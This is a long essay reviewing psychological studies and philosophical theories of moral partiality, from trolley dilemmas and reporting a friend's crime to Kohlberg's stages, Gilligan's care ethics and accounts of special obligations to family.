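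The students were more willing to sacrifice a stranger than a relative or best friend, but the size of the difference depended on what they would have to do. Of the 306 students, 127 gave different answers for a relative and a stranger in the trolley dilemma, and 120 of these would sacrifice only the stranger. In the footbridge dilemma, 48 gave different answers, and 46 of these would sacrifice only the stranger. Most students would not push even a stranger off the bridge, so the relationship could make less difference to their answers.

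Disliking someone did not consistently make participants more willing to sacrifice that person than a stranger. Among the same 306 students, slightly more would push a disliked person than a stranger off the bridge, but in the trolley dilemma slightly more would sacrifice the stranger. Among the 628 who considered only one victim, ratings for disliked people, criminals and strangers did not differ significantly, but participants protected relatives and best friends more. When people can't compare victims side by side, they seem to distinguish mainly between those close to them and everyone else.

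Hao and colleagues call this favouritism "apparent unfairness", but they also claim to have found "latent fairness", meaning that people do not protect others in proportion to how well they know or like them. They turned each student's unwillingness to harm a victim into a protection score from 1 to 6, and compared it with the student's ratings, on the same scale, of how familiar and likeable the victim was. Strangers, criminals and disliked people generally got much more protection than these ratings would suggest, while relatives got slightly less. Hao and colleagues think adults may be trying to stop their relationships from affecting their judgments.

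It is hard to infer from the scores whether people correct for favouritism, because the protection and liking scores measure different things. A 5 for "moderately should not" push someone isn't equivalent to a 5 for "moderately like" him. A student who thinks that pushing anyone off a bridge is murder would give a criminal the highest protection score, even if she gave him the lowest score for liking. He would get far more protection than her feelings suggest, but she would not be correcting for favouritism, since her rule doesn't depend on relationships. The scores do show that people give considerable protection even to those they dislike.

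### Reporting a friend's crime

A conflict also arises when someone close has wronged a stranger. If your friend steals a stranger's phone, you can't protect your friend without letting the victim down.

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 83 people how likely they would be to report someone for each of seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to stabbing a shop owner to death. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), their answers averaged 5.32 when the offender was a stranger, 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. They were about a point less willing to report a relative than a stranger, but even for relatives the average was slightly above the middle of the scale.

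Waytz and colleagues think people deciding whether to report someone must weigh fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, against loyalty, which requires favouring one's own group. In their sample, people who valued fairness over loyalty were somewhat more willing to report offenders (a correlation of 0.28). But one of the values questions was whether people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong, which is close to asking whether to report them.

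An experiment with 142 other people gives better evidence. Half wrote short essays on why justice is more important than loyalty, and half argued the opposite. The average willingness to report a relative was 4.44 after the essays favoring justice and 3.56 after those favoring loyalty. For strangers the averages were 5.48 and 5.37, which was not a significant difference. This makes sense if loyalty discourages people from reporting, because they have no particular loyalty to a stranger.

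Participants who had just praised justice may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, so Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays and the questions as two separate studies. The difference for relatives shrank from 0.88 points to 0.59 but remained significant. In a further study, people who recalled reporting someone cited fairness as their reason, while those who recalled keeping quiet cited loyalty. Encouraging fairness over loyalty also increased actual reporting in an online marketplace.

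Loyalty can also be a reason to report wrongdoing. An accountant who reveals a colleague's fraud may be disloyal to the colleague but loyal to the firm or its customers. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties and may find it easier to report wrongdoing when they think about the larger group they belong to. So a person who reports a friend can be reasoning from a relationship as much as one who stays silent.

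Weidman, Sowden and colleagues (2019), in *Punish or Protect?*, studied what people expect to do when someone close to them behaves immorally. A post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of a police officer asking whether you saw your friend steal a smartphone. Across ten studies with 2,847 people, participants consistently expected to protect close offenders, particularly when the offence was severe.

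Closeness matters most when a friend has done the most harm, perhaps because a serious crime usually brings a serious punishment, so the friend has more to lose. People also probably hesitate little before reporting a stranger for a serious crime, which would widen the gap between how they treat strangers and friends even if they protect friends no more than they do for a minor one.

These participants were predicting their behaviour, and people may act differently when a real officer is waiting for an answer. Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, notes that the predictions could be wrong in either direction, since Weidman and colleagues suspected that people underestimate how readily they would lie for someone they love. Evidence from real misconduct is consistent with the imagined cases. In *When the ones we love misbehave*, a report of four studies,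 participants recalled misconduct in one study and recorded it day by day in another. They judged close offenders more leniently and felt less desire to punish them. But these findings concern feelings and evaluations, and someone who forgives a friend may still refuse to lie to the police for him.

### The gap between "would" and "should"

Someone who expects to lie for her brother may not think she should. In *What We Would (but Shouldn't) Do for Those We Love*, Soter and colleagues (2021) asked participants both what they would do and what they should do. Participants thought they should protect a close offender more than a distant one, but they expected to protect close offenders far more than they thought they should.

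This gap matters because people usually disagree about the standard for calling partiality a bias. Someone who thinks everyone deserves equal treatment can call it a bias to help a cousin first, but the people in McManus and colleagues' studies would mostly reject that standard, since they thought better of the character who chose the cousin. People who expect to protect a guilty friend more than they think they should, however, fail by their own standard, so a critic doesn't have to persuade them to adopt a different one.

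By their own standard, though, not all of their partiality is wrong. Suppose Anna would lie to the police for her brother whether he had stolen a phone or seriously injured someone, but would not lie for a stranger in either case. If she thinks she should lie about the phone but not about the injury, she approves of favouring her brother over the theft and criticises herself only for being willing to lie about the injury. Soter and colleagues' participants seem to have been in a similar position, since they endorsed some partiality but expected to show more.

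Some participants may also have said that one should cooperate with the police rather than lie to them because that answer is more respectable, while privately thinking that loyalty comes first. The gap would then partly reflect a difference between public and private standards.

Weidman and colleagues found that people became less inclined to protect a close offender when they thought about the situation in the third person, asking, for instance, "What should Anna do?" instead of "What should I do?". The SPSP post suggests that this helped them reason more objectively. If so, people may favour their friends partly because they are too involved to think clearly. But thinking in the third person also distances people from the relationship itself. A woman who believes that being an offender's sister is a reason to protect him will not accept that she judges the case better when she views herself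 as a stranger would.

People also do not empathise equally with everyone but believe they should, according to the University at Albany's *Psychology research finds we don't empathize with others equally*. One reason they endorse equality here but not in John's story may be that people can sympathise with a stranger without sympathising less with a cousin, but can't spend the same afternoon carrying furniture for both.

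### Friends, spouses and leaders

How much impartiality people want from someone depends on that person's role. Everett and colleagues (2018) studied how people see those who think we should help others regardless of any connection to us. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Should charity begin at home?* reports that the more than 2,000 volunteers the researchers surveyed wanted leaders to help those in greatest need first, but were less enthusiastic about a friend or spouse who did so.

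Someone can consistently hold both views. A friend who gives you no more attention than anyone else hardly seems like a friend, while a mayor who spends the road budget on her friends' streets is abusing her position. People may also hold both views out of self-interest. Most people are not friends with the mayor, so they would lose if she favoured her friends, but they would gain if their own friends favoured them.

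Law and colleagues found that when someone helps distant people to the detriment of close ones, others can judge the helper's relationships to be of lower quality. This judgment in turn made participants less cooperative with the helper. Impartial people may therefore suffer socially for the good they do.

Real friendships may survive impartiality better than these judgments suggest. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* compared altruists and typical adults, along with people close to each group. The people close to the altruists did not report worse relationships, though people who would have minded the impartiality may never have become close to an altruist, or may have left. Altruists can also be very generous to strangers without taking anything from a friend, if they give money or time they would otherwise have spent on themselves.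 Participants who read about a spouse who treats everybody alike may be imagining a sacrifice that real spouses seldom have to make.

### India, Japan, China and the United States

In *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, Baldwin, Berg and colleagues count about 25 experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, in which people protected loved ones who had done wrong. All of them took place in the United States. Psychologists often describe American culture as individualistic and many Asian cultures as collectivistic, meaning that people there see themselves more as members of groups. Collectivism could make people protect their friends more, because they feel more bound to them, or less, because they care more about society as a whole.

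In an earlier study, Miller and Bersoff (1992) found that when a responsibility to a friend or relative conflicted with a rule of justice, Indian participants put the responsibility first more often than Americans did. Baldwin and colleagues found the opposite in Japan. In the first of their four studies, 361 Americans and 336 Japanese thought of a real person they were close to or distant from, then imagined seeing that person commit a crime and being asked about it by a police officer. They rated how likely they would be to report the person, and the researchers converted the ratings into a protection score from 1 to 6.

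| Offender | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| Distant | 3.45 | 3.15 |

American and Japanese participants did not differ significantly in how they treated distant offenders. Both groups protected close offenders more than distant ones, by about 1.1 points in the United States and 0.4 in Japan. Americans tended to think it was loyal not to report the offender, especially a close one. Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to think reporting was loyal, however close the offender was, as if their loyalty were to society. The cultural difference disappeared when Japanese participants imagined being the victims themselves. Baldwin and colleagues take this to mean that concern for society explains the difference, because less was at stake for society in those cases.

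The researchers used convenience samples from online platforms and did not register their analyses in advance. Still, if the results hold, one can't predict partiality from a general label such as "collectivistic", because India and Japan would both get the label yet differ from the United States in opposite directions. The conflicts also differed, since the friend in Miller and Bersoff's stories typically needs help and has done nothing wrong, while the friend in Baldwin and colleagues' scenarios is a criminal.

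*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines a different question, which is how people in China and the United States judge wrongs done to them by a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. Participants imagined scenarios such as doing 80 per cent of a job and being given only half of the pay by the other person. In the first study, 454 Chinese participants rated such acts as least immoral when a parent did them (4.86 out of 7) and most immoral when a salesperson did (5.50). The third study compared 301 Chinese with 273 Americans. The Chinese judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more strictly than the Americans did, but parents more leniently. Ding and colleagues conclude that relationships influence moral judgment more in China.

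That conclusion calls for caution because the Americans were 44 years old on average and the Chinese 28, and people may well judge their parents differently at those ages. The study included no friends or strangers, so it can't show how Chinese people weigh a friend against a stranger. Ding and colleagues also report the same confidence interval for two different comparisons, one in their second study and one in their third, although one study used a 7-point scale and the other a 100-point scale. At least one of these intervals is probably a mistake.

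### What partiality depends on

The second of Ding and colleagues' studies suggests that partiality depends on the kind of relationship and the kind of act together. Its 236 Chinese students rated unfair acts, such as eating more than an equal share of a meal, as less wrong from a parent (4.76 out of 7) than from a salesperson (5.29). They rated disloyal acts, such as failing to stand up for you when others unfairly attack you, as more wrong from a parent (5.36) than from a salesperson (4.83). People forgive their parents for taking too much food, but they expect their parents to defend them and don't expect this from a salesperson.

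Moral judgments also depend on the role of the person who acts. In the last study in *What We Owe to Family*, 196 of the 388 participants read about people whose jobs require impartiality. One was Debbie, a professor who gets emails from two students, a stranger and her cousin's daughter. Both want to meet on their only day off to talk about graduate school. Participants thought better of these characters, and thought they had fulfilled their obligations better, when they helped the stranger instead of the relative. This reverses the result for John and his neighbours. When only one person needed help and the character refused, it made no significant difference whether that person was a relative.

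So the same people who expect John to help his cousin would probably object if he gave her a job at his company. They can still think his family matters, but as an employer he has duties to the other applicants that he didn't have to the stranger down the hall.

The manager who must choose between long-serving employees and recent contractors has a role like Debbie's, and people would most likely think it wrong of her to spare a cousin. But the manager's tie to her nine-year employees comes from the job, while Debbie's tie to her cousin's daughter comes from outside the university. Both students have the same claim on Debbie as a professor. Someone who wants managers to ignore family ties can therefore still think that a good manager should take nine years of service into account.

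## Is relational reasoning a less mature way of thinking about morality?

People who think John should help his cousin before a stranger give weight to a family tie. Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, thought that people who justify moral judgments by affection or family have not fully developed their moral reasoning. He divided moral reasoning into six stages and put this kind of reasoning at the third. Thoma (2023) recalls that researchers in the 1960s and 70s compared every other model of moral thinking with Kohlberg's. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that he had mistaken a different way of thinking for an immature one.

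### How Kohlberg scored moral reasoning

Kohlberg told people stories in which moral values conflict, then asked what the main character should do and why. In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. It costs him $200 to make, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, tries to borrow the money from everyone he knows but raises only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg (1971), in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, reports that 75 per cent of a representative sample of American adults thought stealing the drug was wrong, though most said they might do it.

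Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that the score depends on the reasons people give, so two people who both say Heinz should steal the drug can be several stages apart. Kohlberg built the stages from interviews with 75 American boys. The table shows what people at each stage think makes an act right, and why they think a person's life has value.

| Stage | What makes an act right | Why a life has value |
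|---|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment | The person has property or status |
| 2 | It serves one's own needs, often by trading favours | The person is useful to themselves or others |
| 3 | It pleases or helps others, and is well meant | Relatives and others love the person |
| 4 | It fulfils a duty and maintains social order | Life is sacred in a moral or religious order |
| 5 | It respects rights and rules that society has agreed on | Everyone has a right to life, and the community benefits |
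| 6 | It follows universal principles of justice | Every individual deserves respect |

Kohlberg claimed that people everywhere go through these stages in the same order, though many stop before the end. In Taiwan, he asked boys whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for an expensive funeral. Kohlberg called this a classic stage 2 answer. It is also a crude form of transactional reasoning, since the boys compared what the man would lose in each case.

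Relational answers usually score one stage higher than transactional ones on Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Kohlberg asked a boy, Tommy, whether a doctor should kill a fatally ill woman who wants to die because she is in pain. At thirteen, Tommy said her husband wouldn't want it, because he could get a new wife but it wouldn't really be the same. Kohlberg put this answer at stage 2, since Tommy valued the woman partly for her usefulness to her husband. At sixteen, Tommy said that people can't become as attached to a dog as to a member of their family. This answer reached stage 3 because Tommy now valued the woman for her family's love. But Kohlberg pointed out that this gave Tommy no reason to value her life if she had no husband, or if her husband didn't love her.

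This is a good objection to Tommy's answer. A hospital should not give up sooner on patients who have no visitors. But the objection only shows that affection can't be the whole reason a life matters. Someone can believe all lives matter equally and still think Heinz has a reason to risk prison for his wife that a passer-by doesn't have. The marriage may explain why Heinz should be the one to save her, even though her worth is the reason somebody should. An answer about the marriage will seem inadequate to a scorer who is looking only for an account of her worth.

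Kohlberg described advanced forms of exchange, but not of attachment to particular people. Exchange means trading favours at stage 2, but by stage 5 people think free agreements create obligations, and reciprocity is among the principles of stage 6. One young man, Richard, did mention love in an answer that Kohlberg put at stage 6, but as a principle for all human relationships. In Kohlberg's scheme, a child who reasons from exchange can therefore advance by finding a better version of it, but a child who reasons from attachment has to learn to justify moral judgments without it.

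### Jake and Amy

In *Images of Relationship* (2005), a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book, Gilligan examines how two eleven-year-olds from the same class answered the Heinz dilemma.

Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug, even if he didn't love his wife, and expected a judge to agree. He said that a life is worth more than money, and that the druggist could earn his thousand dollars later from rich patients, but Heinz couldn't get his wife back. He compared the dilemma to a maths problem with humans. His answers scored as a mixture of stages 3 and 4.

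Amy thought that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that he could borrow the money. She said that if he stole the drug, he might go to jail, and his wife might get sicker while he couldn't get her any more. She thought Heinz and the druggist could find another solution if they talked for long enough. The interviewer kept repeating the questions, and Amy became less confident, until she was saying only that stealing wasn't right. Her answers scored as a mixture of stages 2 and 3, a full stage below Jake's.

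Gilligan thinks Amy was answering a different question, and that the interviewer mistook this for evasion. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should act, assuming that meant stealing, while Amy assumed he should act and was considering whether stealing was the best way. Jake saw a conflict between life and property, which he could settle by deciding which was worth more. Amy thought the problem was that the druggist had failed to respond to a dying woman, so she looked for a way to make him understand what would happen to the woman.

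In the interviewer's defence, Kohlberg's story says that Heinz has already tried to borrow the money and asked to pay later, which are the solutions Amy suggests. She may not have accepted the terms of the question. Still, in real life a first refusal often isn't final, and a story that allows only two options can't measure how good someone is at finding a third. The manager who must choose between her long-serving employees and her contractors might first ask whether everyone would accept shorter hours. Asking would probably make her a better manager, even if a researcher could call it dodging the dilemma.

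Kohlberg's objection to Tommy doesn't apply to Amy either. She said it isn't right to withhold something that would keep another person alive, and that Heinz should try to save even a stranger with nobody nearby. Neither opinion depends on anyone's love for the patient. The scoring may therefore have missed, among other things, an ability to see general principles.

Amy reasoned more explicitly from relationships when the interviewer asked how to choose between responsibility to oneself and to others. Jake recommended giving a quarter to others and three quarters to yourself. Amy said it depended on how close the other person was and whether someone else could help them. She ranked a job below a husband, parent or close friend, but thought you might put yourself before someone you barely knew. Her answer is longer and less tidy than Jake's, but it is coherent because she explains what would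 change it.

### Do women reason differently from men?

Gilligan chose Jake and Amy to illustrate a problem of interpretation, and two children can't show how boys and girls generally differ. But she did think the problem mostly affected women. *In a Different Voice* (Gilligan, 1985) recounts that Kohlberg and his colleague Kramer had described stage 3 as typical of women and adequate for their lives, which centred on personal relationships. Gilligan argued that because Kohlberg had derived his stages from studies of boys and men, any way women differed could only look like a failure to develop.

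This criticism combines a claim about who reasons from care with a claim about how good such reasoning is. If men and women reason from relationships equally often, a scale that undervalues this reasoning will lower everyone's scores, and comparing the sexes won't reveal the problem. If women score lower, the cause could be something else, such as less education.

The psychologist Lawrence Walker reviewed the evidence on stage scores in a 1984 article, reprinted in *An Ethic of Care* (Larrabee, 1993). Of the 108 samples that allowed a comparison of males and females on Kohlberg's measure, only eight clearly favoured males. When he combined the studies statistically, the male advantage was not significant (p = 0.23). In several of the studies that favoured men, the sexes also differed in education or occupation. In one, nearly all the men had careers in business, management or the professions,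 while only 6 per cent of the women had jobs.

Diana Baumrind, another psychologist, replied that Walker's method made it too hard to find a difference. The dispute concerned the highest stages that adults reach, but adult samples made up only 16 per cent of the studies he combined. Many studies also gave no usable statistics, and Walker counted these as showing zero difference, which would hide any small differences they had found.

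In Baumrind's own sample of 303 well-educated parents, 57 per cent of the men typically reasoned at stage 5, compared with 46 per cent of the women. The men's lead was significant only among parents with postgraduate degrees. Among those with two years of college or less, the women scored higher, though this group included only six men. About one in ten parents of either sex reasoned at stage 3, so even these results don't support the idea that women remain at that stage.

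*Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) combined studies comparing how much women and men reasoned in terms of care, meaning attention to needs and relationships, and justice, meaning rights and fairness. Women used more care reasoning, with an effect size of −0.28, and men used more justice reasoning, with an effect size of 0.19. These effect sizes are the men's average minus the women's, divided by the standard deviation (Hyde, 2014). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average woman used more care reasoning than about 61 per cent of men, and the average man used more justice reasoning than about 58 per cent of women.

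Jaffee and Hyde conclude that their findings don't strongly support the claim that women mainly use care reasoning and men mainly use justice reasoning. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found a similarly small difference of 0.25 in women's favour. Gilligan was probably right that women reason from care somewhat more often, but the difference is far too small to infer from someone's sex how they reason.

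The same research better supports the idea that a care orientation exists. To compare men and women, researchers needed ways to identify care and justice in people's answers, and they found that both sexes used both. This doesn't show that the two come from separate abilities, or that each person has a fixed preference for one. A care orientation also isn't quite the same as relational reasoning. Amy's principle that people should share a life-saving drug expresses care, but it doesn't appeal to any tie between the druggist and the patient.

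### Why relational answers score low

Researchers can change how mature people appear by changing the scoring manual. Walker describes a study in which the psychologist Constance Holstein scored the same answers under an older and a newer version. The men's most common stage was 4 both times, but the women's rose from 3 to 4. Anne Colby, who helped revise the manual, said the changes should stop scorers from underestimating women who talked about relationships, love and caring. This suggests that Gilligan's criticism of the older scoring had some merit, even though the average difference between the sexes turned out to be small. More generally, scores from the original and current manuals correlated at only 0.39.

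Kohlberg checked whether different judges scored the same answers the same way, and Crain reports that their agreement was high. But this only shows that the judges could apply the rules consistently. Judges who have all learned to score appeals to affection as stage 3 will agree about Tommy whether or not his reasoning is immature.

The order in which children develop these ways of thinking doesn't show which is more mature either. Even if Kohlberg was right that people appeal to affection before universal rights, a later way of thinking isn't always a better one. People also acquire some prejudices later than their sympathy for others. Kohlberg recognised that he needed a philosophical justification as well as a psychological one, and he found it in an ideal of impartial justice at stage 6. He later removed this stage from the scoring manual because nobody in his long-term study had reached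 it. Baumrind objected that the final stage determines what counts as progress at every earlier one, so the theory still depended on an ideal that the interviews no longer measured.

Wark's *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma* found no difference in moral maturity between men and women among 110 undergraduates. But the students reasoned at a lower stage about personal dilemmas from their own lives than about impersonal ones. The personal dilemmas presumably involved people they knew well, which may have made it harder to think clearly. It may also have given the students more reason to mention relationships, which could have lowered their scores even if they reasoned just as well. Researchers can't separate these explanations using a scale that treats appeals to relationships as less mature.

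The low scores are weak evidence that relational reasoning is immature, because Kohlberg had already decided that the best moral reasoning is impartial. Someone could make the opposite mistake with a scale such as Westover's, which gives the most points to answers that discuss relationships at length.

People can still reason badly from relationships. Gilligan interviewed 29 women who were considering an abortion and described three levels of care reasoning. At the first, a woman thinks mainly about her own survival. At the second, she equates being good with looking after others, even when this harms her. At the third, she recognises that she must avoid hurting herself as well as others. One seventeen-year-old wanted a baby because she was lonely, but chose an abortion after thinking about the responsibility of raising a child. The three levels are a plausible account of how someone's ideas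 about care could mature, but Walker noted that the evidence was anecdotal. Gilligan also had to assume an ideal of good care to rank the levels, just as Kohlberg had to assume an ideal of justice.

### Care as an ethical theory

Philosophers tried to explain what good care is. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), started from encounters between two people, such as a mother getting up at night to comfort a crying baby. In her account, the carer gives the other person her full attention, tries to understand what they need, and becomes motivated to help. The care is complete only when the other person receives it in some way, as when the baby calms down. Often people want to help without thinking about duty. When they don't, Noddings thought they should draw on their memories of caring and being cared for, and on their ideal of themselves as caring people.

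In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held gave more attention to the relationship itself. She thought it was misleading to base morality on agreements between independent adults, because people depend on others as children, when they are ill and often in old age. She valued good caring relations as well as caring individuals, and thought emotions such as sympathy could help people see what they should do, as long as people reflected on those emotions.

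A manager who followed this advice would consider how long each group had worked for the firm, but she would also ask who depends on each worker's wages, who trusted her assurances, and what each person would find hardest about losing the job. She might still keep the contractors if they were in greater need or if the employees could easily find other work. Under care ethics, she should pay attention to particular people, but she doesn't have to protect whoever has been there longest.

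Critics worry that such a theory neglects strangers. Noddings gave them a notorious example when she wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete the care without abandoning people she was already obliged to care for. She later distinguished caring for someone directly from caring about people one will never meet, which can motivate people to support charities and just institutions. Held also thought that care should extend to distant people and that it needed to be combined with justice.

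These replies make the theory more plausible but also less distinctive. To decide how much of her income to give to strangers, a person has to compare their needs with her family's, and she can't do this just by paying close attention to the people she knows. It is easier to explain why strangers matter with an impartial theory, though it may be harder to explain why she shouldn't give them everything.

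The other common objection is that care ethics can help people exploit those who care for them. Larrabee warns that societies dominated by men have often benefited from raising women to be carers. If a woman already looks after her children, her husband and his parents, praising her for it may encourage the rest of the family to leave the work to her. An employer can do something similar by calling the firm a family and then asking for unpaid overtime.

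Gilligan replies with her third level of care, where a woman stops thinking that she alone has no claim to care. Held replies that people should judge relationships as well as maintain them, and that a relationship in which one person dominates another isn't a good caring relation. So care ethics doesn't require the woman to continue as before. But to know whether her family is exploiting her, she has to consider what each of them gives and receives, which requires some transactional reasoning.

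## Do relationships give moral reasons of their own?

A father on a pier has time to save only one of two drowning children, his daughter or a child he has never met. Most people think he may save his daughter, and many think he must. Most philosophers agree, but they explain it in different ways. Some think that being her father gives him a reason to save her that nobody else on the pier has. Others think his basic reasons are the same as everyone else's, and that parents should look after their own children because children in general are better off when they do.

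Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if anyone able to act on it would have it, and agent-relative if someone else in the same position might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of Peter, who could buy Mary a dinner she would enjoy. Her enjoyment is an agent-neutral reason, because it would be a reason for anyone who could buy the dinner. If Peter is her friend, he seems to have a further reason that a stranger with the same money lacks.

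The strength of such a reason also matters. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, distinguishes permission to favour people from a duty to do so. If the father saves the other child, he wrongs his daughter if he had a duty to favour her, but does nothing wrong if he merely had permission. Lange thinks most people believe in both permissions and duties, depending on the case. For example, you are allowed to spend an evening with a friend when you could do more good elsewhere, but you have to feed your children.

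### Projects, relationships and persons

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. Charles Fried had suggested that the man may save his wife because, as Callcut explains, this is no more unfair than drawing lots, since the stranger's spouse could just as easily have been the one in a position to help. Williams replied that a man who needs a moral principle to tell him he may save his wife has "one thought too many", because it should be enough for him that she is his wife.

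This is a good description of how a husband should think, but it doesn't settle what makes his action right. A father can dive in without thinking about ethics, and a principle he has never considered could still justify what he does.

Williams also thought that some commitments, which he called ground projects, are so central to who people are that they give life its meaning. On this view, the father may save his daughter because his commitment to her is central to his life. A stranger on the pier has no such commitment, so he has no special reason to choose her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he worried more broadly that moral theory can alienate people from what they care about most.

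But then the father's reason seems to be about himself. In *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, Um argues that people who think about their projects are thinking about their own lives, while people who think about their families are thinking about those family members. Projects also don't bind people the way relationships do. Someone can give up playing the drums without wronging anybody, but a father can't give up his daughter that way. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler (2004) thinks both projects and relationships can justify partiality, but he too finds an important asymmetry between them.

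Stroud (2008), in *La partialité par les projets*, tries to bring the two closer together. People in close relationships often pursue projects jointly, as when a couple renovates a house, and she thinks this justifies special treatment of the people who share the project. She admits that the result doesn't fully match ordinary partiality. A newborn baby shares no projects with anyone, but her parents owe her a great deal.

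In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler argues that people have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake, and that valuing a relationship in this way is partly seeing it as a source of special obligations. Someone who says she values a friendship, but sees no more reason to help this friend than anyone else, doesn't value it. So people who have good reason to value a relationship also have good reason to think it gives them special obligations. The father has good reason to value his relationship with his daughter, so he has good reason to think he owes her more than he owes the other drowning child.

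The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because having good reason to see yourself as obliged isn't quite the same as being obliged. The account also depends on what counts as a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of neighbours who start a reading group and declare everyone in the area a member. A well-read neighbour might have reason to value her membership, but she breaks no obligation by staying at home. Scheffler could reply that being declared a member isn't much of a relationship, but he would then have to explain how much more is needed.

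Niko Kolodny also thinks relationships are worth valuing for their own sake. Critics object that a father thinks about his daughter rather than about fatherhood. Kolodny answers, as Lange reports, that someone who values a relationship can still focus his concern on the other person.

In *Partiality*, Keller (2013) agrees with the critics and locates the reason in the person being helped. On his view, the father should save his daughter because it would be good for her. Their relationship is only an enabler, a condition that allows something else to be a reason. If you promise to drive someone to the airport, the promise is your reason to drive, and the fact that nobody forced you to make it is an enabler.

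Keller supports this with an example set on a two-level pier. You are on the lower level with a life preserver, and someone on the upper level can see who is in the water. He calls down that someone is drowning, then that it is a good friend of yours, then that it is Donald. Keller thinks your motive is complete only when you hear the name, and that hearing that Donald is inhaling water through his nose would add nothing to it.

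Um replies that the name matters only because you already know Donald is your friend. Also, nobody else is in the water, so the case can't show why you would save Donald instead of someone else. This seems right. The daughter's worth explains why her father should save her, but the other child is worth just as much, so to explain his choice he has to mention that she is his daughter. Keller accepts that the relationship makes a difference, so part of the dispute is about whether to call it a reason. But his account and Scheffler's focus on different things, which can affect what people owe each other.

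### An estranged father and two burglars

Suppose a man hasn't spoken to his father for twenty years, and the father is now ill and needs care. If partiality depends on projects, the son has no special reason to help unless his father still matters in his life. He could get rid of the reason by caring less, but it seems wrong that people could escape a duty to their parents by neglecting them for long enough.

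On Scheffler's account, whether an estranged son has a special duty to his sick father depends on why they stopped speaking. If the father beat him, the son probably has no reason to value the relationship and owes his father only what he owes any sick old man. If the son broke off contact because his father wouldn't pay his gambling debts, he may have good reason to value the relationship even though he doesn't, and so may still have the duty.

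Keller's account is harder to apply because the father's worth as a person hasn't changed, so the answer depends on whether a broken relationship can still enable that worth to give his son a special reason. In earlier work, Keller argued that parents and grown children owe each other help because they can provide goods that neither can get from anyone else. A chance to make peace before the father dies is presumably one of these goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this comes close to saying people should help wherever they can do the most good, which would make the relationship less important than Keller wants.

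Suppose two burglars are close friends, and one asks the other to keep watch during a burglary. If burglary gives their lives meaning, the projects account seems to imply that the other has a reason to help. Scheffler can distinguish the friendship, which they have reason to value, from the criminal partnership, which they don't. On his view, they would owe each other hospital visits but not help with burglaries. Keller can reach the same conclusion more directly, because another burglary probably isn't good for the friend who asks.

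Groups raise the same problem. Ronald Dworkin thought members of a group have duties to each other if they regard those duties as special to the group, as owed to each member personally, and as expressing equal concern for every member's welfare. A white supremacist organisation could meet all of these conditions. Dworkin's defenders might say that its members do have duties to each other but that justice always outweighs them. Even so, it is strange that a shared plan to mistreat people should create any duty. A plausible account must therefore distinguish good relationships from bad ones, and can't treat the mere existence of a tie as enough to create a duty.

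### Can impartial aims explain partiality?

Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best consequences, counting everyone's good equally. Michael Smith describes a problem for them in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Bloggs has $100 to give away, and he gives it to his child even though a stranger would benefit slightly more. If the consequences are otherwise the same, a simple consequentialist has to say he acted wrongly, and most people would find this hard to believe.

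The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought most such conflicts were only apparent, because people are usually well placed to help their families and it hurts more to be let down by a relative than by a stranger. He also thought that if people stifled their natural affections, little would be left to restrain their selfishness. Reductionist theories like this one explain special obligations as applications of more general duties. In *The special obligations objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) examine how much of ordinary partiality utilitarians can accommodate in this way.

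Robert Goodin treats special duties as a way of dividing up work. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986), which he wrote with Philip Pettit, describes them as duties that belong to one agent alone because of that agent's identity, relationships or past. In a 1988 article on fellow citizens, Goodin argued that these special duties nevertheless come from duties everyone shares. A hospital could have every doctor spend a little time on every patient, but patients do better if each has their own doctor. A crowded beach is safer with a lifeguard, because without one every swimmer may expect somebody else to act. Children need adults who know they are responsible for them, and societies usually give this job to parents.

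On this account, the father should save his daughter because she is his responsibility, and the system works best if people do the jobs they have. The account also explains why, when parents die or run away, responsibility for their children goes back to everyone, who must then find someone to do the job. But the tie between father and daughter is only a convenient basis for assigning the work. If children did better in state nurseries, Goodin's argument would support giving the job to nurseries, and parents would lose their special duties.

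Goodin had earlier proposed that people have special duties to those who are particularly vulnerable to them. This explains much of what parents owe their young children, who depend on them for almost everything. But it doesn't help much in the pier case, because both children depend on the father equally at that moment.

Smith thinks the best form of the objection is that if many people became consequentialists, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would end up worse off. In a 1984 paper, Peter Railton answers that consequentialists shouldn't always try to maximise the good. A father who regularly checked whether being with his daughter was the best use of his time would be incapable of loving her, and a world without parental love would be much worse. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" therefore develops the character that does the most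 good over a lifetime, even if it sometimes leads him to do less good than he could.

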